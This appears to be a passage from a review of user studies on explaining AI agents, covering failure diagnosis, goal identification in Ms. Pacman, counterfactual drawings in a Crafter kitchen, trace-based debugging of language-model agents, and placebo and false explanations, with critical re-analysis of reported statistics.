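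Such a test matters even when an explanation is faithful. In one of the CEMA scenes, the car enters a junction without stopping because it predicts that another vehicle will wait. When a passenger asks whether this could have caused a collision, CEMA answers that it would not have. That answer relies on the same predictions the car used to plan its move, so CEMA could have given the same answer even if the prediction about the other vehicle had been wrong.

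## Finding the cause of a failure and identifying an agent's goal

When the delivery robot leaves the junction with five units of charge and its battery runs out, its last action is to drive straight on, which explains very little about the breakdown. The decision that caused the breakdown came five segments earlier, and it was a mistake only because the robot's charging threshold was outdated. To find the cause, a person has to look back over the whole trip and work out what assumptions the robot's decisions were based on. Predicting the next action doesn't require either step, so the receptionist, who knows the charging threshold, predicts the robot's action at the junction correctly even on trips that end in a breakdown.

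In longer tasks, the cause can come much earlier than the visible failure. *AgentTether* (2026) traced failed runs of an agent that carried out banking tasks. In 62 of 78 runs, the first mistake came before the visible failure, and the median gap was four required steps.

A single action is also weak evidence of an agent's goal, because many goals can produce the same action. A robot that turns towards a charger might be delivering parcels or patrolling the building. Towers and colleagues designed their goal identification test with debugging in mind, because someone debugging an agent needs to know its goal as well as what led to a single decision. If the agent's designers chose the wrong rewards, it may be competently pursuing a goal nobody wanted, as with the robot that kept returning for repairs.

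### A picture of what the agent expected

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, developed an explanation for people who need to know why an agent failed but can't retrain it. It works with agents that learn a world model, which predicts how the environment will respond to an action:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This is the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. Singh and colleagues train a second model that runs in reverse:

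Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

It learns from the same recorded experience, played backwards. Suppose the agent took one action and the user wanted another, a′. The explanation then takes three steps:

1. The forward model predicts the state that a′ would have led to.
2. The reverse model takes that state and a′, and draws the state that would have come before.
3. The user sees this drawing next to the real scene.

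The drawing is a changed-situation counterfactual, meant to show how the world would have had to be different for the agent to choose a′.

The method is useful because the reverse model is not fully accurate. It was trained only on the kitchen with the stove in place, so it tends to draw that kitchen even after someone has removed the stove. An accurate reverse model should draw the kitchen without the stove, because a step forward followed by a step back should end where it began. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the model's drawings come from the range of states it was trained on.

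The drawing therefore shows what the agent is used to, which may not be exactly what would make it act differently. Singh and colleagues report no test of whether the agent would choose a′ in the scene the model drew. Huber and colleagues ran such a test on their redrawn Pacman frames, and the agent did not choose the intended action in about half of them.

### Finding what had changed in the kitchen

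The experiment used a modified version of Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Agents had to collect ingredients on a 15 × 15 grid and make coffee in a kitchen. The recipes were invented, with ingredients such as lava, so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about coffee.

Singh and colleagues deliberately made each agent brittle by training it in a single unchanging layout. They then changed one thing in the layout and recorded the agent failing at the task or doing it inefficiently. The 33 people in the control group saw a video of each failure and four snapshots from it, one from the moment the agent went off course and three from random moments. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw the reverse model's drawing beside each snapshot.

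Participants then stated the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. Only one of the 16 combinations was correct, so guessing would succeed about 6% of the time. The numbers of correct answers below were calculated from the published percentages.

| What had changed | With drawings | Without drawings | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object the recipe didn't need was missing | 10 of 37 (27%) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 0.006 |
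| A needed object had moved | 32 of 37 (86%) | 11 of 33 (33%) | < 0.001 |
| Something blocked a needed object | 23 of 37 (62%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 0.003 |
| A needed object was missing | 31 of 37 (84%) | 14 of 33 (42%) | < 0.001 |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% | < 0.001 |

This supports the hypothesis that the drawings help people recognise the causes of failures. The last row treats several answers from one person as independent, but the result doesn't depend on that row, because the others each use one answer per person and show a clear difference. The p-value in the first row is one-tailed; a two-tailed test would give about 0.007.

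It is less clear whether participants learned about the agent's policy, as Singh and colleagues conclude they did. Participants had to say what had changed in the kitchen, and the treatment group could compare the changed kitchen with drawings of the familiar one. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped just as much, without any model of the agent's world. Giving a control group such a photograph would show how much the drawings add. There may be no such photograph, though, and if an agent has trained in a thousand kitchens, there is no single original kitchen to draw.

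The scenario in which an unneeded object is missing comes closest to testing whether people understood the agent. Anyone who knows the recipe can see why there is no coffee if the stove is missing, but the absence of an object the recipe doesn't need can only matter because of how this agent learned to act. Without drawings, people did no better than guessing, and even with drawings nearly three quarters got it wrong.

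The other three hypotheses concerned how participants felt, and the results supported all of them. The treatment group was more satisfied with the error reports (p = 0.004), gave higher trust ratings (p = 0.034) and reported a lower mental workload (p < 0.001). The drawings did not slow participants down; both groups took about three and a half minutes per scenario.

The trust result is the weakest and the hardest to interpret. It would not be significant under a strict correction for four hypotheses, which would require p < 0.0125. Singh and colleagues predicted that participants would trust the agent more, but participants had just watched it go wrong in every scenario, so more trust would be hard to justify. At least one of the trust statements referred to "the tool". If participants took this to mean the error report, their higher trust was reasonable, since the drawings had helped them.

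### Four agents playing Ms. Pacman

In the Crafter experiment, people who received the explanation did better and felt better about it. In the goal identification study by Towers and colleagues, people's performance did not match how they felt about it.

They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward:

- *Eat dots:* +1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts:* +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while it is blue.
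- *Survive:* +0.5 for every time step.
- *Lose a life:* −0.5 for every time step, so that the agent gains by dying quickly.

The last goal makes no sense to a human player. Towers and colleagues included it because a person debugging an agent also has to recognise irrational behaviour.

Each of the 100 participants answered four questions with each of four explanations, in random order. For each question, they saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and chose that agent's goal from the list. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

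| Explanation | What participants received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similar example | A video of what the agent did in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Reward forecast | Text and a chart of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Next action | A sentence stating the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | An image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

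The reward forecast seems to have helped somewhat, but its score came mainly from one goal. People recognised the agent that tried to lose a life 50.5% of the time. Each goal accounted for a quarter of the answers, so accuracy for the other three must have averaged

(4 × 34.9 − 50.5) / 3 ≈ 29.7%.

Towers and colleagues explain that this was the only agent with negative rewards. A participant could identify its goal from the minus signs alone. They could then rule out that goal for the other three agents, and guessing among the remaining goals would be right 33% of the time. So there is little sign that the forecast helped people tell the three positive goals apart.

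One goal also raised the overall score for the next-action sentence. Accuracy was 46.5% for the agent that tried to survive and averaged about 23% for the others. Participants chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers with this explanation. If they had chosen it that often regardless of which agent they saw, they would still have been right about the surviving agent 36% of the time.

With the saliency map, the most popular answer was wrong for all four agents. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and neural networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a goal. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it, because random guessing would produce the same result about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32).

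Participants did better than guessing for every goal only with the video, with accuracy from 40.5% to 69.3%. They still confused goals that lead to similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, they chose energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than dots (46 answers against 41).

Towers and colleagues point out that the two most successful explanations describe the agent's future, while the other two describe only its next action. But the reward forecast's lead came from the minus signs, so the video is the only evidence for explaining the future. The video was also the only explanation that showed the agent playing, so it may have worked because people could watch more of the agent's behaviour. A control group that saw ordinary clips could have tested this.

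The low scores may partly reflect careless answers. Towers and colleagues included no attention checks after the comprehension questions, and some participants said the task or the explanations confused them. People who spent longer on the questions were also more accurate (r = 0.325). Towers and colleagues call this correlation weak, but with 100 people it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, nobody got more than 9 of the 16 questions right.

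### Confidence and felt understanding

After each answer, participants rated their confidence in it. After finishing with each kind of explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how easy it made the goal to identify and how well it helped them understand the goal. "Confident answers" below includes answers rated "confident" or "very confident".

| Explanation | Ease | Felt understanding | Confident answers | Correct among these |
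|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar example | 3.23 | 3.56 | 271 of 400 | 57% |
| Reward forecast | 2.61 | 3.01 | 180 of 400 | 37% |
| Next action | 3.06 | 3.50 | 220 of 400 | 28% |
| Saliency map | 2.72 | 3.23 | 188 of 400 | 24% |

Participants rated their understanding of the goal almost as high with the next-action sentence (3.50) as with the video (3.56), but with the sentence they identified the goal correctly only about half as often. A sentence such as "the agent will move left" is easy to understand, and people may have mistaken understanding the sentence for understanding the goal.

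Confidence was also a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Across all four explanations, people were right in 38% of their confident answers and 31% of the rest. Accuracy rose noticeably with confidence only for the video. When shown the next-action sentence, people gave 48 answers with the highest confidence, and ten were correct.

The video came first on every rating as well as on accuracy, so a researcher who used only the ratings would have correctly picked it as the best explanation. But they would have ranked the next-action sentence a close second, and they couldn't have known that most people who felt they understood the agent from that sentence were wrong about its goal.

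These results don't show whether an explanation made people more confident than they would have been without one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) offers better evidence, though for single decisions. Participants answered a question, then saw an AI's prediction, then an explanation of it, and could revise their answer at each stage. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 (p = 0.010), while their accuracy went from 49.8% to 48.8%, a difference well within chance.

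### Would a causal explanation reveal the goal?

Towers and colleagues did not test any explanation built from a causal model, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have done better than the video or worse than the saliency map.

There is reason to doubt self-ratings in studies of causal explanations, because a causal model doesn't stop people from overestimating how much they understand. The opposite can also happen, as in the 120-participant StarCraft II study, where people predicted the agent better but didn't report significantly more understanding.

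The goal identification test would need changes to assess causal explanations fairly. Answers from the action influence model end with the agent's goal, so a participant could copy it. A high score would show only that participants could read the answer and that the designers had put the right goal in the causal graph.

In Ms. Pacman, energy pills let the player eat ghosts whichever of the four agents is playing. The graphs for the four agents would differ only in which variables lead to reward, so without those final links a graph would be nearly useless for this test. To find out whether people can infer a goal from causes, researchers could remove both those links and the goal from the explanation. Participants would then have to work out the goal from what the agent's actions make possible and which alternatives it passes up.

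The Crafter result is more directly relevant, since the drawings are counterfactuals. It supports using counterfactuals to find the cause of a failure when the environment has changed. It provides little evidence about failures caused by a badly chosen reward, where there is no change in the environment to spot.

### Diagnosing agents built on language models

Many people now have to find out why an agent built on a large language model failed. Such agents write software or operate a web browser over many steps, and they leave a trace, which records their reasoning, actions and results. Much of a trace is in plain English, so it may seem to explain the agent's behavior already.

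*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In the first, participants used a web-browsing agent and could read its full trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

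In the second study, participants judged finished answers with the help of different summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, while a "specification" listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family would bring no guests. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly in 9 of 23 cases (39%) with the flowchart and 15 of 23 (65%) with the specification. With so few judgements, the gap could be due to chance. It could also be due to the tasks, which differed between the two summaries.

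Participants who accepted a wrong answer often gave as their reason that the agent's process looked reasonable. The sequence of steps is part of the causal history of an answer, but a reader who finds every step plausible can't tell from it which step was the mistake. A list of assumptions better shows what the answer depends on, since a reader can see that different assumptions would have led to a different answer.

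For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18 standard deviations). The study had only 12 participants, so it could easily have missed a useful improvement in accuracy. When participants overlooked an error, they were more confident that the agent was right with the new interface than with the old one (0.85 standard deviations).

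The most direct test of a causal explanation is in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026). Ten software developers and ten people in non-technical jobs each diagnosed three failures of a coding agent. They had only the raw trace for one failure, the trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice for another, and a structured report for the third. The report contained a diagram of the run, a statement of the root cause, a counterfactual about what would have led to success, and suggested fixes.

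| | Raw trace | Chatbot explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause accuracy, developers | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Root cause accuracy, others | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Confidence out of 7, developers | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Confidence out of 7, others | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

These differences are very large, and confidence rose along with accuracy. But the report stated the root cause, so participants could score well by repeating it. The study doesn't show that people can diagnose a failure themselves after reading such a report, or that they would notice if the report were wrong. Noticing errors matters because the program that classified the failures was right in only 26 of 32 cases.

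There are also reasons to be cautious about the numbers. With ten people and one failure each, marking answers right or wrong could only give multiples of 10%, so Joshi must have given partial credit, but does not explain it. The paper's list of failures classes 1 of 32 cases as a planning failure, while its discussion gives the share as 43.8%.

A language model wrote the root causes in these reports after reading the trace. A program can also establish a cause by experiment. *CausalFlow* (2026) changes one step of a failed run and reruns the rest to see whether the agent now succeeds. None of the user studies described here gave participants causes found this way.

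Two other studies tested tools that organise a trace without naming a cause. In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 developers layered summaries of a failed run by a team of agents. The developers reported 3.67 failures on average, compared with 2.25 with plain logs, and their confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. The study had no agreed correct diagnosis, so nobody could check whether the reported failures were real. Developers agreed with each other more when they used the summaries, but the tool marks steps as failed, so they may just have agreed with the tool.

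The tasks in *AgentStepper* (2026) did have correct answers. Its debugger shows a one-sentence summary of each step and every change that a coding agent makes to the files. Participants with the debugger found the planted or known bug in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for those with ordinary logs. The paper calls the difference significant for both bug-finding tasks, but the counts do not support this. In each task, three of five people succeeded with the debugger and one of six without it (exact test, p ≈ 0.24).

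The two groups answered general questions about a run almost equally well, with median scores of 67% and 64%, so the debugger may help people find bugs without giving them a much better overall picture of the agent. One of the bugs prevented the agent's changes from reaching the files, although the agent received a message that they had succeeded. The debugger exposed this bug by letting participants compare the message with the files. The drawings in the Crafter study similarly placed what the agent expected next to what was there.

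In *XAgen*, Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025) report that eight people found a flowchart with automatic error detection more helpful than logs for locating failures. They measured only opinions, but plan to measure accuracy and speed.

People can be confident in faulty work even when they receive no explanation. For *Looks Fine to Me*, a study of 36 programmers, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in a coding agent's work that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants missed the defect in 43 tasks, and in 34 of these they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

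Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative. Sixteen people caught one such defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they caught the defect (p = 0.014). People may be better at reporting what they did to check an agent's work than at judging whether they have understood it.

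## Causal content and manner of presentation

People who receive a causal explanation of an agent usually also receive other things that could improve their understanding, such as more text, a diagram, more time to think about the agent or the chance to ask questions. If they do better than people who received no explanation, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the causal content. In the 120-participant StarCraft II study, the causal explanations and the simpler ones given to another group differed in their diagrams and wording as well as in the length of their causal chains.

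Researchers can separate content from form by presenting the same content in different forms or by changing the content while keeping the form fixed.

### One policy in four formats

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, took the first approach. Their agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and its policy was a small decision tree with three levels of tests. Each of 231 online participants saw this policy in one of four formats:

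- a diagram of the tree
- a paragraph of text that a program generated from the tree
- a modified text with simpler wording and indentation
- a program made of if-else statements.

All four give the same conditions for the same actions, so their causal content is identical.

Participants watched four clips of the car and chose what it would do next from five options. They then answered the same four questions again with the explanation. After adjusting for first attempts, people with the tree got 1.26 more of the four questions right than people with the modified text (p < 0.001), and 1.14 more than people with the plain text (p < 0.01). These gaps are about 30 percentage points, twice the gain from causal explanations in the StarCraft II study. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but changing the format can evidently have as large an effect as the effects that researchers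 credit to causal content.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ c·δ (with the explanation) − Σ c·δ (without it)

Here δ is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Trees beat the modified text by 2.5 points on this score, and programs by 1.4. The number of right answers is easier to interpret, because the score can rise even when a participant has learned nothing. Someone who gets all four questions right both times, but whose confidence goes from 0.6 to 1, gains 1.6 points.

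The ratings showed the opposite pattern. Participants rated the modified text as more useful than the tree (p < 0.05) or the program (p < 0.001), and they found the program harder to use than any other format. The format did not significantly affect trust.

The less computer science participants knew, the better they predicted with the modified text relative to the tree and the program. More experienced participants also had a weaker preference for text over programs. The published estimates don't make clear whether beginners predicted better with text than with a tree, or whether the tree just helped them less than it helped others. Only 46 participants had any experience of computer science, so the average result mostly describes people without it.

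Before the questions, half of the participants saw a video in which the car crashed, and the other half saw one in which it reached a finish line. Both videos came from the same policy. People who had seen the crash had a worse attitude towards the agent (p < 0.05), but their prediction scores were no lower. Their attitude may have been justified, since the policy could crash. But the result also means that one event outside the explanation can change people's ratings without changing how well they understand the agent.

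The study had no group that answered the questions twice without an explanation, so it can show only that some formats helped more than others, not how much any of them helped.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared two types of explanation that differ in content as well as form.

A saliency map is a picture of the agent's input, with brighter colours on the parts that had more influence on its output. To make the maps, Anderson and colleagues changed one property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or altering the object's health by 30%, then ran the agent's neural network again and measured how much its output changed. Because this is an intervention on the agent's computation, the maps are causal in the sense that they show what the agent's estimates depend on. However,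 they don't show why an object matters or whether changing it would have led to another action.

Reward decomposition, which the COViz study also used, treats an action's Q-value as a sum over the sources of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

For the delivery robot that stores returns in a table, the values at four units of charge would split like this:

| Action | Delivery | Steps | Flat battery | Total |
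|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the charger | +20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight on | 0 | −4 | −20 | −24 |

Reward bars are causal because the agent picks the action with the highest total reward, so the parts shown in the bars determine its choice. The bars also show what the agent is trying to gain or avoid, but not the facts about the situation that make an outcome such as a flat battery likely.

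The agent in this study played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four quarters of a map. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost points for damage to itself or its friends. The 124 participants came from a university, and none studied computer science or had taken an AI course. In a two-hour laboratory session, each saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they first predicted the agent's target and then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they wrote down how the agent made decisions, and the researchers marked their answers against a list of concepts.

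People who saw both types of explanation, bars and maps, wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither type alone produced a significant improvement. Anderson and colleagues conclude that people needed the combination, but this is stronger than the evidence allows. In a design like this, the difference between "both" and "neither" always equals the average effect of the bars plus the average effect of the maps. It is therefore the easiest difference to detect whenever both types help a little, even if neither depends on the other. When Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw bars with everyone who didn't, the bars had a significant effect (p = 0.012). The same comparison for the maps gave p = 0.086.

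Another possible reason people understood the agent better with both maps and bars is that they spent longer thinking about it. At every decision, they took longer than the control group, and the difference was greater than the differences for the maps-only and bars-only groups added together. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Content seems to have mattered too. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent expected penalties for attacking its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. The agent had learned to expect them during training, when it sometimes attacked friends at random. The participants couldn't have worked out this expectation from the rules of the game or by spending longer on the map, because it was a quirk of this agent.

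Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, people with both explanations predicted worst and the control group predicted best. At one of these, someone in the control group reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, and was right. Someone with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health and whether each object was a friend, which overcomplicated an easy question. At two other decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing.

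### The choice of scenes

Any explanation of a single action comes with a particular scene, and some scenes reveal more about an agent than others. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of the scenes separately from that of saliency maps.

They showed 133 online participants short videos of three Pacman agents with different rewards. Half of the participants saw five moments picked at random from each agent's play. The other half saw five varied moments in which the agent's choice mattered most, measured by

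importance = (value of the best action) − (value of the second-best action)

Within each half, some participants also saw a saliency map over the video. Huber and colleagues made these maps by working backwards from the network's output, dividing it among the input pixels so that the shares add up to the output. Because this method doesn't change the input, it doesn't test what would happen if the pixels were different, so the maps are causal in a weaker sense than those in the strategy game.

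Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, gaining points for right choices and losing points for wrong ones. They also judged which agent in each of the three possible pairs would play better.

| Scenes | Saliency maps | Mean score for picking objects | Correct comparisons of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% |
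| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

People who saw important scenes were better at picking the right objects than people who saw random scenes, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). They were also better at comparing agents, but significantly so only without maps (p = 0.014). The maps did not significantly improve performance on either task. With random scenes, the maps may have made it harder to pick the right objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035.

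Many participants seem to have ignored the maps, since they mentioned them in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their choices of objects. In pilot studies, some people misread the maps, thinking that an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. Among the 17 people with more advanced knowledge of AI who compared agents, those who saw maps did better than those who did not, but each group had only four or five of these people, so this could be chance.

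The videos of important scenes helped more than the maps did, although they included no causal statements. A study that adds causal explanations to well-chosen scenes therefore needs a control group that sees the same scenes without the explanations.

### Empty and false explanations

A placebo explanation has the form of a reason but gives the reader no new information. If people do just as well with a placebo as with a real explanation, the content can't be what helped them.

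In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared types of explanation using a chess program that recommended moves to online participants. During up to ten practice puzzles, one group received only the recommended moves. A second group also read placebo explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the program always recommended the best move. A third group instead read informative explanations such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then tried up to five puzzles without help.

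The score for each puzzle was 1 / √(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

| Explanation | Practice | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebo | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 |

In the test, people who had read informative explanations did better than people who had read placebos (p = 0.024). For a sense of the difference, someone who solves a puzzle in the minimum two moves scores 0.129 in 30 seconds and 0.102 in 48. Both groups read messages in the same chat box, so this is fairly direct evidence that the content of an explanation can help people learn. However, Shymanski and colleagues appear to have treated each attempt as independent, although 70 people made the 208 attempts they analysed. A correlation of just over 0.1 between one person's attempts would make the result non-significant.

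The informative explanations were not significantly better than no explanation. Whenever a message appeared, the rest of the screen blurred briefly, which interrupted every group except the one without explanations. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that the interruptions annoyed people. The placebo group was interrupted in the same way, so it is the better control.

During practice, the placebo group did significantly better than the group without explanations (p = 0.024), even though the placebos contained nothing useful. Receiving messages may have helped, or the groups may have differed from the start. If the study had stopped after practice and tested only these two groups, it would have appeared to show that empty explanations improve performance.

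Satisfaction with the program did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = 0.851). According to the abstract, the study demonstrates that almost any explanation increases satisfaction, but the results don't support this, because placebo explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied than no explanation did. The ratings also did not show which explanations had helped. The study tested whether people could find good chess moves, not whether they understood how the program chose them, so it is only indirect evidence about explanations of agents.

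*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a better placebo. Participants judged how large a model's errors were, and some of them read an explanation that a language model had written for a different case. It had the style and approximate length of a real explanation, but its content didn't apply. Accuracy was 45.0% without an explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the wrong one, differences well within chance. Confidence was higher with the right explanation (p = 0.002) and probably also with the wrong one (p = 0.051). The model made single predictions, but the same placebo would work for a sequential agent if participants read a real explanation of another decision or another agent.

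Even faithful information can work like a placebo if people can't interpret it. In a case study from *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), a robot displayed the values it assigned to its possible actions. Participants didn't know what the numbers meant or which actions they belonged to. They found this robot the hardest to understand, but judged it more intelligent.

Giving reasons doesn't always improve people's opinion of an agent, however. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction*, Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues (2022) had two simulated robots play a board game. Both robots talked, but one explained its moves while the other only announced them. The explaining robot seemed livelier and more human-like, but people did not rate it as more competent, intelligent, likeable or safe.

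False explanations are a stricter test than empty ones because they can contain as much information as accurate ones. In *What did my car say?*, participants watched the same drive with three versions of the car's explanation. When the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but the wrong cause, a cyclist crossing. The third got both wrong. The length, voice and display hardly changed between versions.

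Even when only the cause was wrong, satisfaction with the explanation fell from 6.38 to 3.13 out of 10. So people's ratings depend on causal content, at least when they can see that it is false. The error was easy to see in this study because the pedestrian was on the screen and each participant saw all three versions of a scene. The researchers did not test whether people could predict what the car would do.

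False causes are harder to detect when they concern the agent's policy. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* that lay participants struggled to notice invented facts. Their method copies an agent's policy into a decision tree and gives the tests that led to an action to a language model, which then explains the action in plain language. For comparison, they also had the language model write explanations from examples of the agent's behaviour, or with no information about its behaviour.

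An expert checked explanations of a simulated rescue agent in 20 situations where two different strategies would have led to the same action. When the agent's strategy was to explore first, the language model identified that strategy in 18 cases with the decision tree and in none without it. A language model can therefore supply an experiment with explanations that are similar in style but differ in faithfulness to the agent.

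### How to isolate the causal content

None of these experiments changed only the causal relations in an explanation of an agent and then tested whether people could predict it. Such an experiment would need at least three versions of each explanation, with equal length, layout and reading time. For the delivery robot, they could be:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Correct relations | The robot turned because its charge was below five units. It charged in order to deliver the parcel. |
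| No relations | The robot turned at the junction. Its charge was below five units. It charged and delivered the parcel. |
| Wrong relations | The robot turned because it was carrying a parcel. It charged in order to continue its usual patrol. |

Each text is 18 words long. A fourth group would see only the robot's behaviour, so researchers could also measure the effect of having a text to read.

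The version without relations is the hardest to write, because readers may guess the cause from the facts. Someone who reads that the robot turned and that its charge was low will probably infer that the low charge made it turn. To prevent this, every version could also list the same irrelevant facts, such as the time of day and the weight of the parcel. Readers of the version without relations would then not know which fact mattered.

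The version with wrong relations shows whether people use what they read, but it is a poor baseline because people may predict worse with it than with no explanation. The wrong relations also must not contradict anything on the screen.

The test questions have to separate the true cause from the false one. Under both explanations, a robot with three units of charge and a parcel will turn, so asking about that case is useless. If the robot has nine units and a parcel, readers of the correct explanation should expect it to go straight on, while readers of the wrong one should expect it to turn. To test participants' mental models, the researchers should remove the explanation before asking these questions.

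The experiment would also need more people than most of these studies had. If half of the 1.2 extra correct predictions in the StarCraft II study came from the causal relations and the rest from the facts and their presentation, the difference to detect would be 0.6 predictions. With that study's standard deviation of about 1.4 predictions, an 80% chance of detecting it would require groups of about

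16 × (1.4 / 0.6)² ≈ 87 people,

almost three times as many as the 30 in each group of that study.
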